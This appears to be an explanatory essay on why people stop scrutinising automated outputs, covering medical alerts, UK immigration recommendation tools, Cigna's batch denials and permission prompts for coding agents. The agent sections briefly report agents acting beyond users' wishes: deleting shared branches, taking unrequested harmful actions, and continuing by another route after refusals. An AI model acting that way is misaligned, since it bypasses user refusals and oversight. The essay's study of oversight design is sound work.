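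Suppose that 20 in every 10,000 prescriptions at a hospital would cause a dangerous drug interaction. Software that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the safe prescriptions would give 19 true alerts and 499 false ones. Only 3.7% of the alerts would be real, so a doctor who dismissed every one would be right more than 96% of the time. Under the earlier rule for when to check, reading an alert may not seem worth the effort because the chance of a real problem is so low.

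If the hospital makes the software less sensitive, so that it catches 80% of dangerous prescriptions and wrongly flags 0.5% of safe ones, the software gives 16 true alerts and about 50 false ones. About one alert in four is now true, but the software misses four dangerous prescriptions instead of one. If doctors read 90% of alerts after the change, up from 30%, they catch about 14 dangerous prescriptions instead of 6.

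The result depends on those reading rates. If doctors read 90% of alerts in both cases, they would catch about 17 dangerous prescriptions with the more sensitive software, and the change would be a mistake. A hospital therefore needs to measure how its staff respond to alerts before it chooses a threshold. Coding agents that keep asking for permission may wear their users down in the same way.

### How device makers look for use errors

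Medical device makers have a formal process for finding use errors. The international standard, IEC 62366, dates from 2007. In the United States, the main guide is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), which is not legally binding. The FDA revised it in 2026, but Research Collective, a consultancy, reports that the central framework is unchanged.

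A manufacturer starts by describing who will use the device, where they will use it and what the interface includes. It then does a task analysis, which breaks use of the device into steps, and lists the mistakes people could foreseeably make at each one. A task is critical if doing it wrongly, or not at all, could cause serious harm. The FDA puts more weight on how severe the harm would be than on how likely it is, because the probability of a use error is very difficult to determine and many errors are discovered only when people try the device in a simulation.

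The manufacturer then tries to remove the hazards. Engineers generally prefer to change the design first and use warnings or training only for the hazards that remain, because warnings and training work only if users remember them and pay attention. Finally, people who represent the intended users carry out the critical tasks with the finished design, while testers watch for errors and interview the participants afterwards.

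The FDA's list of use-related hazards makes it hard for manufacturers to blame users. It includes devices that require more than users can manage, devices that work differently from what users expect, and bad habits, such as clicking "accept" without reading, that the manufacturer anticipated and could have designed for.

### What the process would require of an AI recommendation screen

Imagine a tool that recommends antibiotic doses to hospital doctors. The screen shows a drug, a dose and a green "accept" button, with the patient's data on another page. Slides that the FDA published in 2026 include a template for a use-related risk analysis. A shortened version for this screen might look like this:

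| Task | Possible use error | Potential harm | Design change | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the dose suits the patient | Doctor accepts a dose that relies on an old kidney test | Overdose | Show the test result and its date beside the dose | Give doctors cases with outdated tests and count how many accept |
| Reject a wrong dose | Doctor accepts it to avoid writing an explanation | Wrong treatment | Make rejecting as quick as accepting | Compare how often doctors reject wrong doses in each version |
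| Act on the right patient | Doctor accepts a dose meant for the previous patient | Allergic reaction | Put the patient's name beside the button | Have doctors switch between patients under time pressure |

All three tasks are critical because a mistake in any of them could seriously harm a patient. A small-print warning that the tool can make mistakes would not be enough if doctors still accepted wrong doses in the tests.

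The test needs seeded errors, known mistakes that the testers place among the real outputs. Without them, if 2% of recommendations are wrong and each doctor sees 20, about two thirds of the doctors will never see a wrong one. The test also needs enough doctors. If one doctor in ten would accept a particular wrong dose, a test with 15 doctors has a 79% chance of showing this at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁵), while a test with five has a 41% chance. Tests of this size can reveal that an error happens, but they are a poor way to measure how often.

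These tests are also likely to make doctors look more careful than they are. Participants know that someone is watching, and they haven't used the tool for long. Bainbridge expected monitoring to fail after months of seeing the tool get things right. A manufacturer would need to repeat the test with doctors who have used the tool for some time.

Software updates raise a similar problem. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*, reports on new advice about manufacturers' submissions to the FDA. If a change affects critical tasks but the existing safeguards still work, the manufacturer can consider explaining this, with objective evidence, instead of running a new validation test. An update to an AI tool can weaken the safeguards without changing what appears on the screen. If the model becomes more accurate, doctors may check its outputs less,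 so earlier test results on how many errors they catch may no longer hold.

The FDA's definition of a use error is also awkward to apply here. It covers an act or omission that differs from what the manufacturer expected, leads to a result the user did not expect, and did or could cause harm. Device failure must not be the sole cause of that result. If the screen gives doctors no way to spot a wrong dose, the device alone may be at fault, in which case there is no use error. Accepting a dose unchecked is a use error only if the manufacturer expected doctors to check it. Some clinical software falls outside US device rules if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

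*The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes a broader criticism of this approach, arguing that the field tends to treat variation in how people work as a liability, although few of its solutions would work without it. Checking AI outputs often depends on such variation. For example, one of the academics found a passage by deleting a word from the search. A screen that made everyone follow the same checking steps could leave less time for such improvisation.

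### How the two traditions differ

Research on dark patterns examines whose interests a design serves, so it can identify exploitation, while human factors engineering examines the errors a design produces and can measure them. The two approaches often lead to the same conclusion about a design. For example, a missing link to a source makes errors harder to catch and may also save the company money. But each approach can miss problems that the other finds.

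Suppose a public hospital builds its own tool to read scans, and a radiologist spends all afternoon confirming each result. The tool is nearly always right, and the radiologist gradually stops looking closely. The hospital gains nothing from the missed errors, and no easy change to the screen would keep anyone's attention for four hours. This is not a dark pattern under the three premises set out earlier, because the third does not hold. A human factors engineer would still object that the job requires more attention than people can sustain, and would suggest shorter sessions or a different division of work.

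Suppose a prescribing tool offers two equally safe and effective drugs. It always preselects the more expensive one, whose maker pays the software company, and puts the other behind three clicks. Doctors accept the suggestion and patients recover. A usability test for harm would find none, and there was no use error because the doctors did what the software company expected. Researchers who study dark patterns would identify the preselection and the obstruction, and would ask who paid for them.

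Woods came across commercial motives for withholding explanations as early as 1985. Some developers of commercial systems worried that explaining a system's solutions would help competitors build a similar one. Others feared that good explanations would teach users enough to leave and compete with the company. A usability test could show that people miss errors without these explanations. A company that omitted them by oversight may then add them, but one that omitted them to protect its business may do so only if a customer or regulator insists.

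## The unequal effort of accepting, rejecting and changing an output

A company can fully explain its system's outputs and still discourage scrutiny by making them harder for people to override (reject or change) than to accept.

The recruiter from the earlier example loses £5 if a wrong score stands. Suppose the software requires a written explanation for each rejection, which takes five minutes, or £2.50 of the recruiter's time. Ignoring the risk of rejecting a correct score, it is in the recruiter's own interest to reject only if the chance that the score is wrong seems higher than 50%. If rejecting took 30 seconds, or £0.25, that threshold would fall to 5%.

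Costly rejection also makes checking less worthwhile, because a check is useful only if the user acts on what it finds. The earlier rule becomes

p × d × (L − r) > c

where r is the cost of rejecting. For the recruiter, the five-minute explanation cuts the value of a check from £0.08 to £0.04, and a ten-minute one cuts it to nothing, even if the evidence is already on the screen.

An effort asymmetry can take several forms, most of which can have a legitimate purpose.

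| Form | How it favours the output as given | Possible good reason |
|---|---|---|
| Extra steps or written reasons for rejection | Accepting takes a click, while rejecting takes a form | The reasons may reveal faults in the system |
| Preselected acceptance | The output takes effect if the user does nothing | Outputs are nearly always right and delay is costly |
| Batch sign-off | One click accepts many outputs, but rejecting one means opening it | The cases are almost identical |
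| Shorter period for undoing an acceptance | Acceptances become final before rejections do | Someone has to act on acceptances promptly |
| A choice limited to yes or no | Anyone who wants a third outcome has to work outside the tool | The rules may allow only two outcomes |
| Regenerating the whole output | Changing one part puts the others at risk | The parts may depend on each other |

### The Home Office's IPIC tool

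The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend people for enforcement action. The fullest public account of it is Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint from the campaign group to the UK's data protection regulator. The complaint draws on training manuals and other records that several organisations obtained through freedom of information requests. The Home Office heavily redacted many of these records.

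IPIC applies "business rules", which include or exclude people according to fixed conditions. It doesn't use machine learning, although Privacy International called it an AI tool in an earlier analysis, *Automating the hostile environment*. IPIC is still relevant here because a caseworker would face the same buttons if a language model produced the recommendations.

The Home Office first piloted IPIC in 2016 and now has separate sets of rules for different kinds of work. One set helps prepare people for removal from the UK, another concerns people who have absconded, and a third picks out cases to share with other public bodies, which may then charge someone for hospital treatment or investigate their benefits.

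For removals, the caseworker sees the person's details under tabs such as "barriers", "family status" and "vulnerability". The manual instructs caseworkers to consult the Home Office's case databases too before deciding whether the recommendation is appropriate. The caseworker can then accept the recommendation, reject it or put it on hold.

Caseworkers can accept an IPIC recommendation without explaining why. To reject one, they must choose a reason from a drop-down menu, then update other Home Office systems so that IPIC does not recommend the person again. They must also choose a reason if they are unsure and put the case on hold. Afterwards, they have five days to change an acceptance and 20 days to change a rejection.

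Privacy International calls these features "design nudges" and argues that they encourage caseworkers to rubber-stamp recommendations, particularly when the Home Office is trying to clear a backlog. It also argues that accepted recommendations need closer scrutiny than rejected ones, because accepting a recommendation is likely to harm the person concerned.

Having to give a reason adds effort, but perhaps not much. Choosing from a menu could take a few seconds, and for removals the box for further explanation is optional. Accepting can also create work. When caseworkers accept an output from the rules for digital reporting, which lets people on immigration bail report to the Home Office online, they then have to set the person up separately. Nobody has published timings, so it is unclear which choice takes longer overall. The work that follows an acceptance may influence caseworkers less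 when they click, but that is a guess.

The time limits may also have an innocent explanation. The Home Office acts on acceptances, so it needs a point after which they stop changing, whereas a rejected case can wait. Still, a caseworker who has second thoughts after a week can change a rejection to an acceptance in IPIC, but not an acceptance to a rejection. This difference doesn't apply to people refused under the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens stay in the UK after Brexit. In their cases, both kinds of decision can be changed only until the next weekly set of recommendations arrives.

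Some of the guidance is lopsided too. The manual for those settlement cases has an explicit instruction to review the data before changing a decision, but none to do so before first accepting or rejecting a recommendation. For the data-sharing cases, the Home Office asks managers to alert the team behind the rules if "too many cases have been rejected", without giving a number. A run of rejections or of careless acceptances could well mean that a rule is faulty, but Privacy International mentions no matching instruction about acceptances. These managers do review samples of both accepted and rejected cases, and they can reverse either.

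### The Home Office's reply

In a dispute over how much of this material it had to release, the Home Office said that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections and encourages staff to reject a recommendation when the action isn't appropriate (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2024). It added that accepting a recommendation does not make the action happen, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework systems. It also said that IPIC only suggests which cases to work on next, and makes no recommendations on whether to grant applications or bail.

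The ICO accepted this explanation and let the Home Office keep the remaining redactions. But it was ruling on freedom of information, so it did not assess whether the design makes caseworkers less careful. Privacy International accepts that IPIC doesn't strictly make removal or bail decisions, but argues that IPIC's recommendations lead towards serious decisions, such as detaining someone who comes to a reporting centre.

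Having no targets removes one pressure to accept recommendations, and encouraging caseworkers to reject them may help, but neither makes rejecting quicker. How much the extra effort matters depends on how caseworkers behave, and the disclosed documents contain almost no evidence about that. They do not give override rates, the time caseworkers spend on each case or an estimate of how many recommendations are wrong.

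The closest evidence is a Home Office evaluation of the IPIC pilot, which noted an "increased accepted rate" compared with the previous process. Privacy International cites this as a sign that the Home Office knew of the risk of rubber-stamping. But acceptances would also rise if IPIC picked more suitable cases than the old process did. To separate the two explanations, the Home Office could show caseworkers the same recommendations with and without the requirement to give a reason for rejecting them.

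The case that IPIC's design is a dark pattern is therefore incomplete under the three premises. The Home Office could easily ask for a short reason for acceptances too, which satisfies the third premise. But nobody has yet shown that caseworkers check less than they owe the people affected, or that the design is the cause.

### Reasons for rejection as feedback and as a record

According to the manual, caseworkers give reasons for rejections to help identify problems in the rules or the data. This is a sensible aim. If 40 caseworkers reject recommendations because the person has a pending asylum claim, the rule is probably missing a condition. Written reasons also leave a record that a manager or a court can examine later.

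But reasons for rejections reveal only the errors that caseworkers caught. Suppose IPIC makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and caseworkers reject 60 of the wrong ones. The Home Office gets 60 explanations and learns nothing about the other 40 errors, which lead to wrongful action. If the effort of explaining cuts rejections from 60 to 40, the Home Office will receive fewer reports of problems and may conclude that the rules have improved.

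The reasons caseworkers select may not be very informative. The pilot evaluation found that they chose "not listed" disproportionately often, and it recommended changing the list. A caseworker in a hurry may well choose whichever option requires the least thought.

The requirement to explain rejections creates a record of only the less important decisions. Someone facing removal because a caseworker accepted a recommendation needs an explanation more than someone whose case the caseworker set aside.

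The alternative suggested earlier, asking for a short reason whether caseworkers accept or reject a recommendation, would take fairly little time. If caseworkers accepted 900 recommendations and spent 15 seconds on each reason, this would take almost four hours in total. Giving a reason could also become one more automatic click. Asking about a random tenth of acceptances would take about 23 minutes, and managers would have time to compare those answers with the case files. Another option is to let caseworkers reject first and explain later, which keeps the feedback but removes the obstacle when they decide.

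### A choice between two kinds of tracking

The Home Office's Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT) had a more basic problem, because it left out one of the possible outcomes. Some people on immigration bail who face deportation have to wear a GPS ankle tag, and the Home Office reviews each case every three months. Caseworkers entered details such as health problems and breaches of bail conditions into the EMRT, which then recommended either keeping the ankle tag ("red") or moving the person to a handheld tracker that requires fingerprint scans several times a day ("green").

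The caseworker could accept or reject this recommendation. The EMRT could not recommend an end to monitoring, although the training materials included an instruction to consider one. Its template letters covered only the two kinds of tracking. One letter included the words "I have decided it is proportionate", so the software supplied the caseworker's reasoning along with the result.

Other steps also made the ankle tag the easier outcome. To move someone to the handheld device because of a vulnerability, a caseworker had to confirm that a sufficiently senior official had made the request. An authorising officer then had to approve every move to the handheld device and could send the case back. Keeping someone on the ankle tag seems to have involved only feedback. A second opinion is reasonable when someone may be dangerous, but here only the more lenient decision needed one.

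The Home Office carried out 1,768 quarterly reviews between 22 May and 14 August 2023, a period when it says it was using the EMRT in all cases. It kept 1,542 people on ankle tags, moved 210 to the handheld device and ended monitoring for 16 (0.9%). Privacy International sees that 0.9% as evidence that human review was inadequate.

These figures are outcomes, not override rates, because the Home Office has not published what the tool recommended in each case. Ending monitoring might also have been right for only a very few of these people. But the EMRT could not have recommended ending monitoring, so the 16 cases suggest that caseworkers could do so when they were determined to. The figures would be more useful alongside those for reviews done by hand.

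That comparison may be possible, because the Home Office says it dropped the EMRT in August 2023 after finding too little evidence that the tool made reviews more efficient. Privacy International doubts that the Home Office dropped it. In May 2024 the Home Office told Wilson Solicitors that staff had entered a client's details into a "support tool" during a scheduled review. The published complaint omits the review's date, so the review could have happened before August 2023. In its January 2025 bail policy, the Home Office also said that decision makers may have access to such a tool. That could refer to a tool in use or a planned replacement within IPIC, or it could be old text that nobody removed.

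### Where the complaint stands

Privacy International wants the ICO to stop the Home Office processing data through either tool, or at least to make it comply with data protection law (*PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*). The complaint depends partly on whether the caseworkers' involvement is meaningful in the legal sense.

There is no public sign of a decision. Privacy International's page on the case, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, lists no outcome. When Privacy International wrote *Analysis of the Disclosures following the ICO Enforcement Notice on GPS Tagging*, after a new immigration law passed in December 2025, it was still waiting to hear from the ICO and hoped for developments in 2026.

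### Signing off denials in batches

When reviewers sign off cases in batches, they have to interrupt the process to look at a single case. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna, a large US health insurer, used a system called PXDX to flag claims where the procedure and the patient's diagnosis did not match a list of approved pairs. Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches. ProPublica found that over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

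Denying 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each patient's file would take 25,000 hours, so the batch process saved Cigna a lot of doctors' paid time. It also shifted the work of finding errors to patients, who had to appeal. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine procedures and simply matches codes, without AI. It also said that the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. That matters to patients, but someone with an unexpected bill has still suffered a loss. The timing of the reviews also has no bearing on the charge that doctors signed denials without reading the files. An average of 1.2 seconds leaves no time to read most files. We can't tell from that average how many denials were wrong,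 since a careful reader might have confirmed many of them.

Patients in California filed a proposed class action against Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed, without finally deciding whether the denials were lawful.

### When clerks can override but rarely do

Unlike IPIC, Poland's software for profiling unemployed people had a published override rate. From 2014, job centres used the software to sort people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. A clerk interviewed the person and entered the answers, and the software calculated a profile, which the clerk was allowed to change.

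Clerks overrode the system in fewer than one case in 100, according to Jędrzej Niklas, a researcher who studied it and wrote about it for the research group AlgorithmWatch in 2019. He attributed this to a lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the software was objective. Only the lack of time is a matter of effort in the ordinary sense. Fear of a supervisor discourages overriding in a way that a count of clicks would not measure, and it would do so even if the override button were as large as the accept button.

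The low override rate doesn't prove that clerks failed to check, because it would have been about right if the profiles were correct 99% of the time. That accuracy seems unlikely for a short questionnaire about something as complicated as a person's chances of finding work, but nobody can tell from the rate alone. The rate could also miss some disagreement, because a clerk who disliked a profile could have changed the questionnaire answers instead of overriding the result. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the system's legal basis in 2018, and the government abandoned the system the following year.

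### Changing one part of an output

Users often want to keep most of an output and change the rest. Customisation means changing part of an output, or the settings that produce it, to fit the case at hand. If this is difficult, people may accept an output they know is slightly wrong.

Designers recognised the problem before chatbots became popular. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), by Amershi, Weld and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, set out 18 recommendations for products that use AI. These included making unwanted AI services easy to dismiss or ignore, and making it easy to edit, refine or recover when the system is wrong. To test the guidelines, 49 designers looked for examples of 20 popular products following or breaking them. Those products mostly made small suggestions, such as a route or a film, so dismissing a bad one was often all the correction needed. Dismissing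 a five-page report because one page is wrong also discards the four good pages.

Suppose a chatbot writes the tenant a letter to the landlord containing ten factual claims. The tenant finds one wrong date and asks for a correction, and the chatbot rewrites the whole letter. If each of the other nine claims has a 2% chance of becoming wrong in the new version, there is about a 17% chance of at least one new error (1 − 0.98⁹). At 30 seconds a claim, checking the whole new letter takes five minutes, while checking only the date takes 30 seconds. The tenant may reasonably send the new version unread, or leave a minor mistake in the first one.

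The tenant could also correct the date by hand, so regeneration is a fairly weak barrier to changing text. It is a stronger barrier for images, where someone who wants to fix a misspelt sign may get back a picture with different faces. Regeneration can also undo edits made by hand if the chatbot bases its next revision on its own earlier draft.

Many products now offer a way round this. In October 2024, for example, OpenAI introduced canvas, a ChatGPT feature that let users edit a document directly or select a passage and ask for changes to it. Coding tools commonly mark the lines they add and remove. A provider that has these features in one product would find it hard to argue that they are impractical in another. Sometimes a tool has to change more than the selected passage, since a change to one clause of a contract may require changes to three others to keep the contract consistent. The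 tool could still mark every change, so that the user has only those to read.

Settings raise a different difficulty, because the user has to make the effort first and the benefit is spread over later outputs. If the tenant lives in Scotland and the chatbot keeps describing English law, correcting it might take 20 seconds each time. Setting the location once would avoid this, but if the setting takes five minutes to find, it saves time only after 15 questions. Someone with one question about a deposit won't look for it, and someone who ends up asking 50 may never have kept count. The provider could ask where the tenant lives at the first housing question, which would take a few seconds and mean the tenant didn't have to notice the wrong law.

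## Repeated approval requests in AI agents

AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, often stop to ask the user for permission. Asking too often can discourage scrutiny, because people who have approved dozens of similar requests tend to stop reading them.

### How an approval prompt works

A coding agent is an AI agent that works on software. If a programmer asks one to fix a bug, it may search the project, edit files, install a package and run tests. It does much of this through shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer, including deleting or uploading files. Before running such a command, the agent asks for permission with an approval prompt and waits. The programmer can usually allow the command once, allow similar commands from then on, or refuse.

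Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read and search files without asking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that by default it asked before running commands or changing files. Anthropic replaced this default in August 2026. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, found that some users turned prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer said that approving requests defeats the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

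Reading an approval prompt may not help much either, since it typically shows the command and not its effect. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file. To check it, the programmer would have to read and understand the file.

Refusing a request may also achieve less than it seems to. Another developer in the same study refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued in a different way. The developer couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals.

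Suppose that one prompt in 2,000 is dangerous, that a careful reading would reveal the danger 80% of the time, and that the damage would cost £500 to repair. Under the earlier rule for when to check, reading a prompt is worth £0.20. If it takes 20 seconds and the programmer's time is worth £60 an hour, reading costs £0.33, so it makes sense to approve the prompt without reading it. If the damage would cost £50,000, reading is worth £20. But the two prompts may look alike until the programmer reads them.

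Anthropic calls this habit of approving without close attention approval fatigue. It is a close relative of alarm fatigue.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts; an earlier Anthropic post put the figure at 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Sixty-two per cent of users have stopped some prompts from appearing, either by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands or by using a mode that skips permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

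The 97% figure proves little by itself, because most requests are probably harmless. A better test is to seed an error, in this case a request that people should refuse.

Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. They worked in a test environment, and partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and no dangerous command ever ran.

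Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

The automated check blocked 800 commands that testers approved. It missed 116 commands, of which testers blocked six (about 5%). Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, so these testers would have added very little to the automated check.

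The testers had less reason to be careful than most programmers do, because they weren't working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a folder were deleted. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. Even if programmers working on their own projects were three times as likely to catch a dangerous command, they would still miss more than half.

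The fall during a session is harder to interpret. Repetition may have worn people down, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who saw the command after 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it sells models for long unattended tasks and says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). It ran the comparison itself, using plainly dangerous commands, and an automated check may do less well on doubtful ones. In its earlier post, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. These points don't explain the testers' low catch rate, but they are a reason for another group to repeat the study.

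Anthropic's data from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, and the flagging may not have worked equally well for both groups.

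### What developers say they read

Surveys suggest that the problem extends beyond one product, although they rely on self-reported habits. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners how they handled permission requests, allowing more than one answer. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate.

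Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, most of whom used several coding agents, for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. The survey covered seven kinds of agent action, such as reading passwords or connecting to the internet, and 64% of developers often approved at least one kind without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be chance.

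This matters because many of an agent's actions leave no trace in the code. A programmer can read every line of the finished code and not learn that the agent uploaded a file of passwords.

Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Seventy per cent of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many problems they hear about and how many prompts they click. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving six of the seven kinds of action less carefully than others did.

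Developers who inspected diffs, which show the exact lines changed, were less likely to approve actions without scrutiny in four of the riskier categories, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but careful people may also be more likely to inspect diffs in the first place.

### Asking fewer questions

A sandbox can reduce the number of approval prompts by giving the agent a closed-off part of the computer where it can act freely. The agent then needs permission only to reach something outside the sandbox. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, Anthropic found that sandboxing cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

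Removing harmless prompts makes each remaining one more worth reading. If a tool removed 95% of the harmless prompts in the earlier example, about one in 100 of the rest would be dangerous, and reading a prompt would be worth about £4 instead of £0.20. But someone has to set up the sandbox correctly, and Anthropic says that tasks needing access to a network or the rest of the computer break the isolation.

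Agents can also sort actions by risk and ask for approval only when an action could do serious or permanent damage. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action can be undone, with stronger warnings when it can't. Most practitioners already try to sort requests themselves, with 76.6% saying they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If the agent sorted by risk, they wouldn't have to read every prompt to find these requests.

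But fewer prompts don't necessarily make people read more closely. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group decided on every action. A second saw only ten actions picked out by a model, including all seven that overstepped. A third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

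| Group | Average prompts | Oversteps blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Saw actions picked out by a model | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

In the second group, seven in 10 prompts concerned an overstep, compared with seven in 18 in the first, yet the second group approved slightly more of the oversteps. The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the oversteps it was asked about.

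Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the study can't show what happens when a tool cuts hundreds of prompts to a handful. Some of the oversteps people approved were also reasonable. In every group, most of those asked let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the study counted as an overstep because the task didn't call for it.

Agents could also learn from past decisions and stop asking about anything the user always approves. Salerno and colleagues warn against this, because people often approve out of fatigue or to meet a deadline. An agent that treated those approvals as preferences would permanently stop asking about actions the user had approved without paying attention.

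### Reviewing the plan

Another approach is to ask for approval once, before the work starts. The agent lists what it intends to do, and the user can correct or reject the list. The plan is usually in ordinary language, so a user needs less technical knowledge to compare it with what they wanted than to judge a raw command.

A plan can also reveal a misunderstanding before the agent has changed anything, and misunderstandings are among the problems that developers most often act on. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they intervened because an agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

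The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that many people read them, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes they find. A user may reject a sound plan because they have thought of something better or want to add a detail. Anthropic's experiment planted dangerous commands, not flawed plans, so there is no catch rate for plans to compare with the 13.6% for commands.

A plan that looks good can also lead to a bad action. In one incident that Anthropic describes, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work in a project), and it started deleting branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, but a plan that repeated the user's words would have looked fine. Plan review is therefore a good way to catch misunderstandings, but the commands themselves still need some check.

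### Handing routine approval to an automated check

Anthropic let software make most of these approval decisions. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had already set a different default. In this mode, the software allows actions it judges safe and blocks those it judges risky. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

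The experiment is the main argument for this change. If people catch about one in seven dangerous commands, a check that catches most dangerous commands makes the typical user safer and saves time.

The argument is weaker for people who do read their approval prompts. Anthropic conceded in an earlier post that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves each action carefully, and in its August announcement it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The 13.6% catch rate is an average, so it can't be used to determine how many dangerous commands a careful engineer would have caught.

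Some people stopped reading permission prompts because the models improved. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) interviewed two people who work on Claude Code. One used to read every prompt "extremely carefully" and often said no, but now delegates much more. The other could hardly remember pressing "allow". If dangerous commands have become rarer, some of what looks like fatigue may be a sensible response to better software.

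### "Accept all" buttons and collapsed logs

Similar problems arise with the code an agent writes. Some code editors let the programmer accept or reject each edit, but also have an "accept all" button. This is a form of batch sign-off, like the one Cigna's doctors used for denials. The button is useful to a programmer who has read all the edits, but it also lets programmers accept edits they haven't read.

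The surveys give some idea of the temptation but don't report how often people press the button. Among developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 55% found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours until a deadline, "I'm not going to read anything", and they would just test whether the result worked.

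The damage from a bad code edit is often easier to repair than the damage from a command. Programmers normally keep earlier versions of their code, so they can reverse a bad edit if they notice it, but they can't take back a password that the agent has sent to someone else.

Agents also keep a log of what they have done, and companies decide how much of it to show. The software company Tessl reported that Claude Code had stopped listing the files it used and showed only their number, with the details available through a keyboard shortcut. Developers objected that the list had helped them catch mistakes early. A count of three files, for example, doesn't show that one of them contained passwords. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, said the change was meant to make the screen less overwhelming, and wrote on Hacker News that users could get the file paths back by turning on a more detailed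 mode. According to Anthropic's release notes, summaries of the model's reasoning are also now off by default in interactive sessions, with a setting to restore them.

Cherny had a point, since many people don't read long logs. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% said they sometimes skipped or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. But 57.9% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done. Someone can skip the review and still want the record, because they may need it only after something has gone wrong.

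In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of showing an agent's work, with 12 participants in each of three studies. The agent browsed the web to do tasks such as ordering food or comparing ticket prices. When shown the full log, participants found it repetitive and missed small errors that changed the result. One participant believed a log that listed three items added to an online basket, though it held only two.

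Their final design set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. These are small studies, but they suggest that neither a complete log nor a summary is enough. Salerno and colleagues would keep the full record and make the important parts easy to find, such as unexpected behaviour and the files an agent opened. This would help more than a file count, without requiring anyone to read everything.

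### Whether human scrutiny has moved

Auto mode reduces the number of actions people see before the agent takes them. It moves scrutiny elsewhere only if people use the time they save to check something else.

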